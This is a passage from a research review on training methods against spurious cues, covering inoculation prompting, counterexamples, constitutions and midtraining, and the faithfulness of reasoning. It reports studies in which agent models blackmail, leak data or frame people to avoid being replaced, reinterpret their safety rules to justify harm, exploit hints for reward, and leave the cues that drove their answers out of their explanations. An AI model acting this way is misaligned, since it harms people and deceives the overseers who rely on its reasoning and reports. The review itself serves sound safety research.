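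Prompts that attributed the higher ratings to food or shoe size worked much worse than prompts about ambiance, so the training prompt had to name the right cue. In a second experiment, which used food as the cue and did not list the topics, inoculation again did better than every alternative tested.

The prompt's wording also mattered. Describing the pattern worked better than telling the model to give higher ratings to reviews with ambiance. Referring to ambiance as one of the listed categories worked better than referring to reviews "about ambiance", and specifying the ratings for each group made the prompt slightly worse.

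The method was even more sensitive to wording in an experiment on sycophancy. Gemma 2B learned to solve greatest-common-divisor problems from examples in which the user had always proposed the right answer, so it also learned to agree with users. "Behave as if the above solution is correct" was an effective inoculation prompt, but changing "Behave" to "Respond" made it much less effective. Inoculation prompts that asked the model to praise the user reduced praise but did not stop it from agreeing with wrong answers. The best of seven test-time warnings that the user might be mistaken reduced sycophancy only slightly.

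### Predicting which prompt will work

A developer can estimate how well a prompt will protect a model before training with that prompt. Wichers and colleagues measured how much each candidate prompt made the original model rely on ambiance, taking the difference between the model's accuracy on reviews that fitted the pattern and its accuracy on reviews that reversed it. This difference had a correlation of 0.90 with accuracy after inoculated training. In three other experiments, on sycophancy, toxic replies and code written only to pass a given test, the correlation was between 0.57 and 0.69.

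They offer a simple formula to explain the relationship. After inoculated training, the strength of a behaviour under an ordinary prompt is

b + k(t − e).

Here b is the strength of the behaviour in the untrained model under an ordinary prompt, e is its strength in the same model under the inoculation prompt, and t is its strength in the training data. The factor k is the fraction of a change learned under the inoculation prompt that carries over to ordinary prompts.

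Suppose that b is 10, t is 90 and k is 1. A weak inoculation prompt that raises the behaviour to 30 leaves 60 points to learn, so the trained model ends up at 70. A strong prompt that raises it to 80 leaves 10 points, so the model ends up at 20. The same formula applies to behaviour the developer wants. Suppose a useful skill also starts at 10 and is at 90 in the data. If the inoculation prompt has no effect on the skill, the model ends up at 90. If the prompt raises the skill to 60, the model ends up at only 40.

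The second problem appeared in a small test with GPT-4.1 mini. Inoculating against brevity left playfulness almost intact, but inoculating against playfulness also stopped the model from learning empathy, because playful replies tend to be empathetic. A prompt about a cue could cause a similar problem if the cue usually comes with something useful. For example, a prompt to favour long replies may also make a model's replies more complete, so the model would learn less about completeness from the data.

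### Effects that have nothing to do with the cue

The formula also shows how inoculation could appear to work for the wrong reason. An irrelevant training prompt leaves both behaviours at 10 in the untrained model, but if k is 0.4, each still reaches only 42 after training instead of 90. The model has learned both behaviours but expresses them fully only when the training prompt is present.

*Conditionalization Confounds Inoculation Prompting Results* (Riché and Warncke, 2026) reports seven experiments based on earlier inoculation studies. In five of them, irrelevant training prompts, such as a fact about honey or Venus, suppressed some behaviours. In most of the seven, a fixed inoculation prompt also weakened the behaviour the researchers wanted to keep. Replacing the fixed prompt with thousands of rewordings usually restored much of that behaviour, but often brought back the unwanted behaviour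 too.

Riché and Warncke conclude that part of the reported benefit of inoculation comes from the change of prompt between training and testing, but they could not say how much. They used one training run per result, and one of their seven experiments was inconclusive. They did not repeat the ambiance experiment, where prompts about food and shoe size serve as a control for this effect. Those prompts did much worse than the ones about ambiance, so a change of prompt alone can't explain most of the benefit in that experiment.

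### How the behaviour returns

Inoculation is meant to make a behaviour depend on the training prompt, so the model still learns the behaviour. When Wichers and colleagues told the inoculated model at test time that reviews with ambiance have higher ratings, it was less accurate than an ordinary model given the same prompt, so asking for the cue had a stronger effect after inoculation.

Other studies found that the behaviour can return even when the prompt doesn't request it. Much of this work concerns *emergent misalignment*, in which training a model on a narrow kind of bad behaviour, such as writing insecure code, makes it behave badly on unrelated questions. In a separate paper on inoculation prompting, Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025) trained models on insecure code under a prompt that described the model as malicious and evil. The models behaved well by default, but a system prompt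 about writing code could bring the misalignment back, even if it said "You write secure code."

*Conditional misalignment* (Dubiński, Betley and colleagues, 2026) extended this result to prompts with the opposite meaning. The researchers fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on data that included 90 answers matching Hitler's biography, using the inoculation prompt "When roleplaying, adopt an unexpected character". Inoculation worked by default in nine of ten training runs. When asked its name in the format of those 90 examples, the model almost never answered "Hitler", compared with 31% of the time without inoculation. Restoring the inoculation prompt raised the rate to close to 100%. "Never adopt any unexpected characters" also brought the persona back in a substantial share of answers. With "When roleplaying, be funny!", some runs stayed at zero and others reached 90%.

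Telling an inoculated model to ignore ambiance might therefore remind it of the cue. The only relevant result is reassuring, because the test-time instruction about ratings slightly helped most of the inoculated models. But that instruction referred to categories in general and did not mention ambiance.

A different inoculation prompt for the Hitler data suppressed the persona in every run, and only very similar prompts brought it back, so the risk varies with the wording. Dubiński and colleagues also found, in an experiment with false answers to trivia questions, that the inoculation prompt triggered misalignment in about 12% of answers when the model had trained on answers it wrote itself, compared with 22% when it had trained on another model's answers. Milder and opposite prompts triggered none. Including reasoning in the training data also reduced the problem but did not eliminate it.

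Similarity of wording is an imperfect guide to which prompts will bring back unwanted behaviour. *Hidden-State Similarity Predicts Re-Elicitation After Inoculation Prompting* (2026) compared prompts by the internal state they produce in a model just before it replies. Prompts whose state was closer to the training prompt's brought back more of the behaviour, and this measure predicted the effect better than similarity of words or meaning. This is a correlation across two behaviours in one family of models. Using an invented word does not avoid the problem either. In *Inoculation Midtraining with Learned Neologisms* (2026), replacing the invented word with English synonyms, or negating the prompt that contained it, often still brought back bad behaviour.

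Despite these failures, inoculation can greatly improve a model's default behaviour. *Inoculation Adapters* (Riché, Tan and colleagues, 2026) cites a study by MacDiarmid and colleagues in which models learned to cheat on tasks in production reinforcement learning, and inoculation reduced the resulting emergent misalignment by 75% to 90%. For an unwanted cue, the practical effect depends on whether users' prompts resemble the training prompt. An ordinary request to rate a restaurant review may be more similar to a prompt about ambiance than to one about an evil assistant.

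### Adding a few counterexamples

If every training example carries the inoculation prompt, the model is never shown what to do without it. *Don't Inoculate Everything* (Dymkiewicz, Farrelly and colleagues, 2026) therefore combined inoculation with a small amount of counterexample data. In the restaurant case, this method would keep the ambiance prompt on the eight original reviews and add the two exceptions under various ordinary prompts.

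The researchers tested six pairs of behaviours, such as answering in French (wanted) and writing in capitals (unwanted). The two behaviours appeared together in 95% of the training examples, and the other 5% showed only the wanted one. The researchers repeated these clean examples until they made up a quarter of the training, and paired them with prompts that did not ask for the unwanted behaviour. Some of these prompts were neutral or irrelevant, and others told the model to avoid the unwanted behaviour.

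In all six cases, the combination led to less unwanted behaviour under ordinary prompts than inoculating every example did, and on average it preserved more of the wanted behaviour. A control with the same examples, repeated just as often, but with the inoculation prompt on all of them, did better than standard inoculation and worse than the combination. The model therefore learned more from counterexamples when it saw them without the request for the unwanted behaviour.

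When the clean examples were repeated, training with 5% clean examples led to the unwanted behaviour about as often as training with 25% or 50% without repetition. Mistakenly treating an example with the unwanted behaviour as clean made that behaviour noticeably more common under ordinary prompts, while leaving a clean example under the inoculation prompt did little harm. If a developer is unsure whether a review breaks the ambiance pattern, it is therefore safer to inoculate it.

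The model still showed the unwanted behaviour when prompted to. Only one of the six behaviours, sycophancy, resembles following a cue, and the study did not test cues that predict a label, such as ambiance.

### Who has to know the cue

Explanations and inoculation prompts require different knowledge. To write an explanation, a person needs to know why the answer is right. The clearest test is the cluster cue in Ludan and colleagues' study, which annotators could hardly have recognised. Explanations still raised accuracy with that cue from 70.6% to 89.2% on e-SNLI and from 69.2% to 78.6% on CREAK. Annotators didn't have to identify the cue to leave it out of their explanations, because they wouldn't have given it as a reason.

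People might well give other cues as reasons. An annotator who prefers a longer reply could explain that it is "more thorough", and a reviewer could mention the ambiance to explain a high rating. A language model that is given the correct answers and asked to explain them could also cite length or formatting if it associates them with quality. A model trained on such explanations might learn to use the cue, as Lampinen and colleagues' agents learned to follow texture from sentences about texture. Ludan and colleagues did not test explanations that endorse a cue, so their results apply best to cues that nobody would give as reasons.

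Writing an inoculation prompt requires knowing the unwanted behaviour before training starts, which Wichers and colleagues list as a limitation. A nearly right description may remove the wrong thing, as the prompts about praise did. The model must also respond to the prompt before training. In three experiments by Riché and colleagues, the model didn't, and inoculation did poorly. The unwanted behaviour was a cipher the model had never learned in one experiment and hate speech it refused to write in another. In the third, the model had not been trained to follow instructions.

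Their alternative replaces the prompt with an *adapter*, a small set of extra weights trained to produce the unwanted behaviour. They attach it during the main training and remove it afterwards. This method suppressed the unwanted behaviour in all three experiments, and with the simplest version, far fewer prompts could bring it back. Across nine experiments, however, the results were too uncertain to show how much better adapters were than inoculation prompts overall. Developers also still need examples of the unwanted behaviour to train the adapter.

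*Unsupervised Identification and Removal of Spurious Correlations During Fine-Tuning* proposes a method that doesn't require naming the cue. Its premise is that whoever assembles a dataset often determines both the task and the persona in which the model replies, so the two appear together in every example. The method tries to identify the persona from the training data without labels, then prevents fine-tuning from increasing the model's reliance on it.

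## Do written principles carry further than examples of good behaviour?

The written reasons and inoculation prompts in the previous section accompanied particular training examples. A constitution applies to every task and may never mention the unwanted cue. A model that had learned the principle "a rating should reflect the writer's opinion" might ignore "ambiance" as well as "atmosphere" and other cues that nobody had noticed.

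### How a constitution becomes training data

Developers can have a model correct its own answers against the principles, train it on reasoning that cites them, or have it read documents about them.

Self-correction came first. Bai, Kadavath and colleagues (2022), in *Constitutional AI*, used it to train a harmless assistant without any human labels for harm:

1. A model trained only to be helpful answered a harmful request, such as one for help with hacking into a neighbour's wifi.
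2. The model received one of 16 principles at random, criticised its answer in light of that principle and rewrote it. It repeated this step several times.
3. The researchers fine-tuned a pretrained model on the rewritten answers.
4. The fine-tuned model wrote pairs of answers to harmful requests, and another model chose the better answer in each pair according to a random principle.
5. A preference model learned from these choices, along with human judgements of helpfulness, and its scores became the reward for reinforcement learning.

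Crowd workers preferred the resulting assistant to ones trained on human labels for harm. The principles were used to produce 182,831 comparisons. The assistant was trained on these and the rewritten answers, but its training prompts did not include the principles. Adding more principles did not raise harmlessness scores. After too much reinforcement learning, the assistant could add stock phrases such as "you are valid, valued, and cared for" to most of its answers to harmful prompts. The preference model had probably learned to reward such phrases, which would make them an unwanted cue introduced by the principles.

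The second approach is *deliberative alignment*, which *Do Thinking Tokens Help with Safety?* (2026) describes as training models to reason over explicit safety principles before deciding. A developer typically puts the principles in the prompt while a model writes its reasoning and answer, then deletes the principles and trains on the rest. For the review "The ambiance was dismal and the fish was off", the model might recall in its reasoning that a rating should reflect the writer's opinion, note the two complaints and conclude "negative".

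In the third approach, a language model writes thousands of articles, memos and stories about the principles. The model being trained learns from these synthetic documents between pretraining and fine-tuning, in a stage called *midtraining*. For the restaurant task, the documents might include a newspaper's guide for critics or an editor's memo about a bad rating.

Anthropic has Claude use its constitution to generate documents, conversations, responses and rankings of responses, all of which can train later models. In January 2026, the company replaced a list of separate principles with a long document that explains its reasons. That document, *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026), accepts that clear rules are more predictable and make violations easier to identify, but argues that unexplained rules can generalise badly. For example, a developer might train a model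 always to recommend professional help when a user raises an emotional topic, even when this doesn't serve the user. The model might learn that it cares more about protecting itself than about the person it is talking to, a trait that would fit the training examples as well as the rule does.

### One set of cheese preferences, two values

In *Model Spec Midtraining*, Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) tested whether documents can settle this kind of ambiguity. They fine-tuned two copies of Llama 3.1 8B on the same conversations, in which an assistant expressed preferences such as cream cheese over Brie. These preferences would fit a model that values affordable things, favours American culture, or simply likes certain cheeses.

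Before the fine-tuning, each copy was trained on documents about a different model spec. One spec explained the cheese preferences by affordability and the other by a preference for America. After the fine-tuning, the researchers asked both copies about subjects the conversations had not covered. The first copy consistently preferred more affordable art, transport and fashion, and the second took more pro-American positions on economic and cultural questions. Since the fine-tuning data were identical, the documents must have caused the difference, much as sentences about shape or texture determined which feature Lampinen and colleagues' agents used. Copies trained only on the documents generalised less well, so the two kinds of training seemed to work together.

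That last point has proved hard to reproduce. Baines, Bostock and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining*, repeated the experiment on six models and calculated how much the documents and the cheese data added in combination. If T is how often a model's answers express the value, the quantity is

T(both) − T(cheese data only) − T(documents only) + T(neither).

If a model gives pro-American answers 40% of the time with neither kind of training, 50% after the documents alone, 45% after the cheese data alone and 70% after both, the combination adds 70 − 45 − 50 + 40 = 15 points beyond the sum of their separate effects. Of the twelve results (six models and two values), six were clearly above zero, one was marginal and five were indistinguishable from zero. Llama showed an effect of 16 points for America and none for affordability, while Mistral Nemo showed 20 points for affordability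 and none for America. Baines and colleagues had only one training run per result and had to reconstruct some of the data and scoring. Still, in several models the documents seem to have shifted opinions by themselves, without changing what the model learned from the cheese data.

Documents can also influence which of two properties carries over when every training example has both. In *Inoculation Midtraining with Learned Neologisms*, the fine-tuning data consisted of harmful advice written in a particular style, such as German or Shakespearean prose. Some models were first trained on documents in which AIs misbehave only in a special context, marked by an invented word, and the fine-tuning prompts then used that word. Without the word in the prompt, these models misbehaved on 17% of broader tests, compared with 41% for models not trained on the documents, and they still learned the writing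 style. But this result came from a 120-billion-parameter model and did not hold reliably at 30 or 550 billion parameters. An ordinary inoculation prompt did better on most measures and needed no documents.

### From cheese to blackmail

Li and colleagues also applied their method to a more serious problem, *agentic misalignment*. In these tests, a model working as a company's email agent discovers that the company may replace it, and it can prevent this by doing harm, for example by leaking confidential information. The researchers wrote a spec about self-preservation that explained, among other things, how fear of termination can undermine good judgement, and that drew on Buddhist ideas about impermanence. They trained the models on documents about this spec and then on short conversations in which an assistant acted on it. None of those conversations had the assistant use tools or discover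 a threat, so the test data differed in kind from the fine-tuning data.

The table shows the percentage of test runs in which the models took a harmful action. The "repeat" columns show the results from when Baines and colleagues measured the released models again.

| | Qwen2.5-32B | Qwen2.5-32B, repeat | Qwen3-32B | Qwen3-32B, repeat |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No training on the spec | 68 | 67 | 54 | 51 |
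| Conversations with reasoning | 48 | 48 | 14 | 14 |
| Documents, then conversations with reasoning | 5 | 3 | 7 | 11 |

The middle row shows the baseline, which is based on deliberative alignment. Reading the documents first made a very large difference on Qwen2.5. On Qwen3, the reasoning in the conversations had already removed most of the problem, and the documents improved the result by only three points in the repeat measurement. Li and colleagues report that neither the documents nor the conversations alone came close to matching the combination.

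The benefit also depends on how many conversations the developer has. Li and colleagues varied the number from 1,250 to 80,000 and kept the documents fixed at 41 million tokens. With the documents, Qwen2.5 needed about a fortieth as many conversations for similar results. Qwen3 needed a sixtieth as many when the conversations did not include reasoning, and a tenth as many when they did. These savings do not count the documents, which are a large body of machine-written data. With the most conversations, Qwen3 reached almost zero misalignment whether or not it had read the documents, as long as the conversations included reasoning. The test was then too easy to show any further difference. Li and colleagues acknowledge that the documents might add little after extensive training on reasoning.

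### Rules, subrules and reasons

A developer can extend a list of rules by adding more detailed rules or by explaining the ones already there. Li and colleagues compared these options using three specs based on the same five rules. The first contained only the rules, the second split each rule into many subrules, and the third explained the values behind each rule. The second and third were equally long, and all three used the same amount of training data.

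Both additions reduced misalignment and what the researchers call *policy misuse*, in which a model reinterprets its own safety rules to justify a harmful action. On Qwen2.5, the misuse rate was 20% with rules alone, 12% with subrules and 2% with reasons. On Qwen3, the rates were 6%, 2% and 0%. In the restaurant case, subrules might tell a model to disregard ambiance, lighting and décor, while a reason might be that readers use the ratings to decide where to eat well. The reason could help with a cue missing from the list, although Li and colleagues did not test such cues.

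A later experiment found almost no benefit from reasons. In *It's Just a Small Weapon*, Khursheed, Morris and Roger (2026) trained gpt-oss-20b, an open model from OpenAI, on three constitutions with the same five rules. One gave no reasons. Another's only reason for the rules was that the constitution assigned them to the model. The third derived four of the rules from the fifth, which was to be pro-America. For example, its reason for avoiding harm was that America's lead in AI depends on the world's trust.

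Before further training, the model with the derived rules took harmful actions about as often as the original gpt-oss-20b in a test of agentic misalignment, and the other two somewhat more often. The researchers then rewarded all three models for answering harmful requests, which one of the rules prohibited. All three became about equally harmful and argued about equally often that the rule did not apply. The reasons therefore gave no protection against this kind of reinterpretation, although reasons had nearly eliminated it in Li and colleagues' study.

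The two studies' results may differ because the studies gave different kinds of reasons for the rules. Li and colleagues explained the purpose of each rule, whereas an argument from American interests does little to clarify what counts as harm, so it doesn't help a model much in interpreting the rule. Khursheed and colleagues also put the models under much more pressure, since the training directly rewarded breaking the rules. They used one model and trained it once on each constitution, so they could easily have missed a modest effect.

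### Examples that show the reasoning

Examples of good behaviour can also include the reasons for it. Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues tried this in *Teaching Claude Why* (2026) while looking for ways to stop Claude models from blackmailing people in tests like the ones above. They measured how often Claude Sonnet 4 chose blackmail, sabotaged research or framed someone for a crime, and averaged the three rates.

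Training on about 10,000 transcripts of similar scenarios in which the assistant did nothing wrong reduced the rate only from 22% to 15%. The researchers then generated new transcripts with an extra instruction in the prompt, for example to think carefully about the role of AI agents and to act transparently, and removed the instruction before training. In these transcripts the assistant also did nothing wrong, but it discussed its ethical obligations instead of simply passing over the chance to misbehave. Training on them reduced the rate to about 3%, and increasing the data from about 30 million to 85 million tokens reduced it to about 1%.

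A very different dataset matched that result with only 3 million tokens. In its conversations, a user facing an ethical dilemma asks for advice, and the assistant gives advice in line with the constitution but takes no action itself. For example, one user who protects a power grid from cyberattacks asks whether automated defences should be able to act more often without human approval. In a broader automated assessment of misaligned behaviour, the model trained on this advice also did better than the models trained on scenarios like those in the test. Training on those scenarios had lowered the test score without reducing misalignment on other automated audits.

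To find out which part of the process mattered, Kutasov and colleagues left out one step at a time. In the full process, Claude improved each user's message, wrote a reply after being told to follow the constitution, and then rewrote the reply while shown the relevant section. Without the improvements to users' messages, the misalignment rate rose from about 1% to 2%, a difference within the margin of error. Without the final rewriting, it rose to 19%, almost as high as with no training. Claude therefore had to compare each reply with the text of the constitution to produce useful examples, because a general instruction to follow it was not enough.

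This ablation shows that the content of the replies mattered a great deal, but it doesn't show that the reasons in them made the difference. Rewriting could also have changed a reply's tone, its caution or the advice itself. The comparison between 15% and 3% is cleaner because the assistant behaved well in both sets of transcripts, but the extra instructions added both reasoning and values such as honesty and deference to human decisions. A control with reasons taken from other scenarios, like the mismatched explanations Ludan and colleagues used, would help separate these effects.

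### Knowledge of the constitution and behaviour

Kutasov and colleagues also trained models on documents about Claude's constitution and on stories about AIs that behave well. With a large set of both, the blackmail rate fell from 65% to 19%, although the stories were not about blackmail. When the researchers converted the same documents into chat-format questions and answers, the models learned the constitution's contents less well. Models get most of their factual knowledge from documents in pretraining, so they may also learn new facts better from documents.

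A model could learn to recite the constitution without acting on it. To check this, Kutasov and colleagues compared several models trained on different sets of documents. The models that recalled the constitution best also tended to give better answers to open-ended questions about their values, and they blackmailed less often. The researchers conclude that the models had to some extent internalised the constitution.

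This evidence is weaker than it may appear because the models were trained on different amounts of text, and more text could separately improve recall and reduce blackmail. The models also answered differently when asked what Claude thinks than when asked what they themselves think, and this gap remained even in Claude Opus 4.5, a production model.

The effect of the documents lasted through later reinforcement learning on harmless behaviour. But in OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?*, a similar effect mostly faded. OpenAI trained one copy of a model about the size of o4-mini on 230,000 documents in which AIs choose the right action, and another copy on documents in which AIs choose the wrong one. It then trained both copies on mathematics, coding and other reasoning tasks. The first copy still gave somewhat better answers on multiple-choice questions close to the documents,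 but the two scored about the same on most conversational tests. On agentic tasks, neither copy differed significantly on average from a model trained without such documents.

OpenAI used stories and articles about AI behaviour in general, without a spec for the model to follow, and left out safety training to isolate the effect of the documents. Li and colleagues' documents worked well only when combined with examples of the intended behaviour. The OpenAI result is therefore evidence against relying on documents alone, but it is less informative about using them to guide what a model learns from examples.

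### Principles against counterexamples

The Claude results don't show that principles are better than examples at removing an unwanted cue, because Kutasov and colleagues compared principles with *demonstrations*, which show the right behaviour without changing one feature at a time. In the restaurant case, a demonstration could be another glowing review from the magazine, correctly labelled, which would not help separate the diner's opinion from the word "ambiance". Even many demonstrations can be a poor substitute for counterexamples, as Kaushik and colleagues found with film reviews. Human edits also have a weakness, since editors leave some relevant features unchanged. Neither Anthropic study compared principles with minimal pairs of any kind.

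Blackmail is also a different kind of failure from following a cue. Kutasov and colleagues attribute it mainly to gaps in safety training, which leave the model to fall back on how AIs behave in its pretraining text. Their account doesn't involve a feature that predicted the right answer in training and then stopped doing so. In the Anthropic studies, only the cheese experiment set up two explanations for the same data and tested which one the model had learned.

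Baines and colleagues ran a closer test in an invented world where an AI assigns trading voyages to ships' crews. The AI could pick the cheapest crew, or it could follow the Charter, under which a qualified crew is chosen mainly by how few voyages it has had that year and never by price. They made 8,192 fine-tuning examples in which both rules selected the same crew, so, as with the eight restaurant reviews, the labels could not show which rule was right.

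Before fine-tuning, the models were trained on 190 million tokens of documents about dispatchers who follow one of the rules. In a second version of the experiment, the researchers replaced 164 of the examples (2%) with cases where the two rules conflicted and the answer went against the documents. The table shows how often GLM-4.5-Air, a model with about 110 billion parameters, followed the rule in its documents when the rules conflicted.

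| Rule in the documents | All examples fit both rules | 2% of examples contradict the documents |
|---|---|---|
| Follow the Charter | 90% | 13% |
| Choose the cheapest crew | 92% | 46% |

When the examples fitted both rules, the documents determined which one the model learned. This supports the cheese result, and the effect was much larger. But a few examples where the two rules gave different answers had more influence than all the documents. If low price is the unwanted cue, the second row shows that 164 counterexamples halved its use in a model whose documents had all favoured it. That was the strongest resistance to contrary examples that the researchers found. Results were similar on two smaller models, and more documents helped only a little.

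The first row is a warning for developers who hope to correct flawed data with a constitution. Real preference data probably include cases that favour the cue outright, such as a comparison in which an annotator chose the longer reply although it was worse. Many such cases might undo the effect of documents about the right principle. The model that had switched to the cheapest crew still recited and endorsed the Charter in conversation about as often as the model that still followed it, so asking about the principle would not have revealed the change.

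Documents held up better in the blackmail tests. Baines and colleagues reversed the assistant's behaviour in some of Li and colleagues' fine-tuning conversations. With 2% reversed, Qwen2.5's misalignment rate rose from 6% to 31% if it had been trained on the documents, and from 44% to 65% if it had not. The documents still helped at 2%, but with 20% reversed the rate reached 67%, the same as before any training on the spec. Qwen3 returned to its original rate only when 80% of the conversations were reversed.

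The training method can weaken the documents' influence even without contrary examples. In a version of the crew experiment with Gemma-4-26B, Charter documents raised the share of Charter choices by 34 percentage points when the researchers fine-tuned the model on written answers. With reinforcement learning on the same ambiguous cases and no reasoning before the answer, they raised it by only 8 points. When the model reasoned first, it often discussed the Charter, sometimes in phrases that appeared only in the documents, and then chose the cheapest crew anyway.

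### Rules that no example shows

The main attraction of a written principle is that it could cover cases nobody has made examples for. This is hard to judge from the Anthropic results because both studies taught their principles partly through examples. Li and colleagues added conversations that followed the spec, and Kutasov and colleagues' best results without documents came from conversations that Claude had rewritten to fit the constitution.

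Baines and colleagues therefore left some rules out of the examples. The documents covered all seven Charter clauses that can decide which crew gets a voyage. The fine-tuning examples, which this time always followed the Charter, depended on only five. On the other two, GLM-4.5-Air chose correctly 53% of the time if it had been trained on the documents and 19% if it had not. For Gemma 27B, the figures were 37% and 26%. Both models learned the five demonstrated clauses almost perfectly, with or without the documents.

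Many of the documents contained worked examples, such as a memo that compares four crews and explains which one should get the voyage. When the researchers replaced the worked examples of the two missing clauses with the same amount of general description, the documents helped both models less. Some of the apparent learning from a principle therefore came from examples in the documents.

A second invented setting gave a more discouraging result. The models read documents about "Python 4", a fictional programming language with eight unusual rules, and then trained on programs that used four of them. The table shows how often (%) they used the other four rules in problems designed to call for them.

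| | Before fine-tuning | After 256 examples | After 1,024 examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-4-12B | 47.7 | 25.2 | 9.2 |
| Gemma-4-31B | 59.6 | 59.2 | 24.2 |
| GLM-4.5-Air | 74.6 | 67.8 | 49.6 |

Over the same training, use of the four demonstrated rules rose to between 83% and 91%. The models used the missing rules less and less, even though the examples did not contradict them. The models may have learned to write programs like the ones in the examples, which never used those rules.

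A model that rates restaurant reviews might be given the principle that ratings should reflect the writer's opinion, whatever else the review mentions, and then train on examples that separate opinion from ambiance but not from length. It would learn to ignore ambiance but could still rate long reviews too highly. A few examples for each cue the developer knows about would reduce that risk, but only the principle would cover the cues nobody has noticed.

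## Which approach can a model most easily satisfy without giving up the cue?

*Superficial satisfaction* means meeting the training signal while still relying on the cue or on a stand-in for it (another feature that carries the same information, as "atmosphere" does for "ambiance"). The model that endorsed the Charter while choosing the cheapest crew is an example.

The table shows the cheapest way to meet each signal and keep the cue.

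| Approach | What the developer checks | Cheapest way to pass |
|---|---|---|
| Instruction or written correction | The model's account of its answer | Write that the cue played no part |
| Constitution | What the model writes about the principle | Recite the rule |
| Explanation constraint | Attribution scores | Produce a clean attribution |
| Counterfactual augmentation | Answers to edited examples | Learn the marks that editing leaves, and treat edited text as a separate case |
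| Consistency training | Answers with and without the trained cue | Ignore the cue only in its trained form |

Signals that depend on words are the easiest to satisfy, because a model can change what it writes about its answers without changing the answers. Attributions can also look right while the model still uses the cue. Counterexamples and consistency training are harder to satisfy because they require the model to change its answers, at least on the training examples. A model can keep using the cue without planning to deceive anyone, because training strengthens whatever scores well.

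The weakness comes as much from how developers test an instruction as from the method. If they compare the model's answers with and without the cue, the model can't pass by misdescribing those answers.

### Explanations that omit the cue

Turpin and colleagues showed in 2023 that a model's explanation can omit the cue that changed its answer. Models of that period, such as GPT-3.5, switched to the cued answer and then gave reasons for it that never mentioned the cue, as Chua and Evans (2025) recount in *Are DeepSeek R1 And Other Reasoning Models More Faithful?*

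Chua and Evans repeated the test on reasoning models, which write out long reasoning before they answer. They found questions on which adding a cue switched a model's answer to the cued option. Another model judged whether the reasoning described that influence, and merely repeating the cue did not count. The table shows the percentage of cases in which the reasoning passed.

| Cue | Qwen reasoning model | Gemini reasoning model | DeepSeek-R1 | Best model without reasoning training |
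|---|---|---|---|---|
| A professor's opinion | 47 | 68 | 59 | 13 |
| A black square beside one option | 17 | 35 | 25 | 3 |
| An argument for one option | 16 | 47 | 34 | 2 |
| A planted earlier answer | 10 | 0 | 6 | 0 |

Reasoning models did much better than the others, but for most cues they still failed to mention the cue more than half the time. When the user asked "Are you sure?", almost no model described how the question affected its answer.

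Later measurements also vary widely. *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) tested 12 open-weight reasoning models with six kinds of hint. When a hint had changed the answer, the models acknowledged it between 39.7% and 89.9% of the time. Averaged over models, the rate was 53.9% for hints giving a user's or expert's opinion and 35.5% for hints based on an earlier answer. Young also cites rates of 25% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 39% for DeepSeek-R1 from Chen and colleagues (2025).

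These rates depend on the judge. Three automatic methods gave results up to 12.9 points apart on the same 10,276 cases, so small differences between models mean little. DeepSeek-R1's rates of 39% and 59% may differ because of the choice of cues and the standard for what counts as an acknowledgement.

It also matters whether the developer reads the model's reasoning or only its final answer. In *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026), Young searched for hint-related keywords in 10,506 cases where a model gave the wrong answer that the hint suggested. The keywords appeared in the reasoning but not the final answer in 55.4% of cases, in both in 32.4%, and in neither in 11.8%. For GPT-OSS-120B, none of 819 final answers contained a keyword. A keyword such as "pattern" can appear by coincidence, and models might have given some of these wrong answers without the hint. Even so, a user who sees only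 the final answer would miss most of the acknowledgements.

When a model works as an agent, a cue may arrive in an email or a web page instead of the user's message. Gema, Rajani and colleagues (2026), in *Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models*, gave 15 open-weight models questions on divisive subjects, along with either a plain summary of the user's preference or raw material, such as emails, from which the model had to infer that preference. The same text appeared either in the user's message or in a tool's output.

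When their answers matched the preference, all 15 models were less likely to mention in their reasoning that they had decided to tailor the answer if the text came from a tool rather than a user message. They were also less likely to mention it if they had to infer the preference. The gap between user messages and tool output ranged from 8 to 77 percentage points. Telling the models that someone would monitor their reasoning changed the gap by at most 7 points. Since an answer can match a preference by coincidence, these figures don't show how often the cue changed the answer.

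Reading a model's reasoning may also be getting harder. OpenAI reported a substantial decrease in how well developers can monitor the reasoning of GPT-6 Astra, according to *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (Davies and Bearman, 2026).

Reasoning that omits a hint can still be useful. *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) argues that a hint can visibly alter the reasoning even if the model never names it. In one of its examples, a model reinterprets an "electrical path" as a physical path that must stay clear, which leads to the hinted answer. A careful reader could notice this strained step, but would have to compare the response with one given without the hint to find out what caused it.

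### Rewards for leaving it out

Training can make models more likely to omit a cue's influence from their replies. Chua and Evans had GPT-4o score pairs of replies to the same cued question, where only one reply described the cue's influence. GPT-4o strongly preferred the replies that left it out, for every model and cue they tested. A reply looks worse when the model admits to following a professor against its own calculations than when it argues confidently for the same answer.

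Ferreira, Aziz and Titov (2025), in *Truthful or Fabricated?*, studied what happens when an instruction forbids a cue. They gave Llama-3.1-8B maths problems with a "math book" containing each problem's solution, and told it not to use the solutions. To measure its reliance on the book, they replaced that solution with one to an unrelated problem. The model had used the forbidden solution but rarely mentioned it. Accuracy was 18.1 points higher with the real solution present, while the share of explanations that acknowledged the book differed by only 1.6 points.

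The researchers then generated 16 answers to each problem and used a reward model to pick the best one. Accuracy rose from 75.2% to 93.6%, while acknowledgements fell from 2.7% to 1.7%. Most of the accuracy gain did not come from the book, because the difference between the real and unrelated solutions narrowed from 18.8 to 15.0 points.

A second task gave clearer evidence that reliance increased. The model was told not to use stereotypes, then had to choose "his" or "her" in sentences that mentioned an occupation. It made more stereotyped choices in these sentences than in ones with a neutral word instead, and choosing the best of 16 answers widened that gap from 7.6 to 20.9 points. When the researchers trained models on the reward model's preferences, reliance on the forbidden cue grew in seven of eight comparisons across the two tasks, but acknowledgements did not rise as much.

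Rewarding only the final answer avoids direct pressure on the explanation, and Chua and Evans suggest this may be why reasoning models acknowledge cues more often. However, it does not guarantee that models will acknowledge them. Young cites another result by Chen and colleagues, in which models learned through reinforcement learning to exploit hints for reward but mentioned the hints in their reasoning less than 2% of the time.

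As a remedy, Ferreira and colleagues gave the reward model information about whether the answer changed when the cue was absent. If removing the solution changed the answer, the reward model could then penalise an explanation that denied using the book. This reduced misleading explanations in both tasks. The remedy works only for a cue the developer already knows about and can remove.

### Matching whole replies can hide a cue

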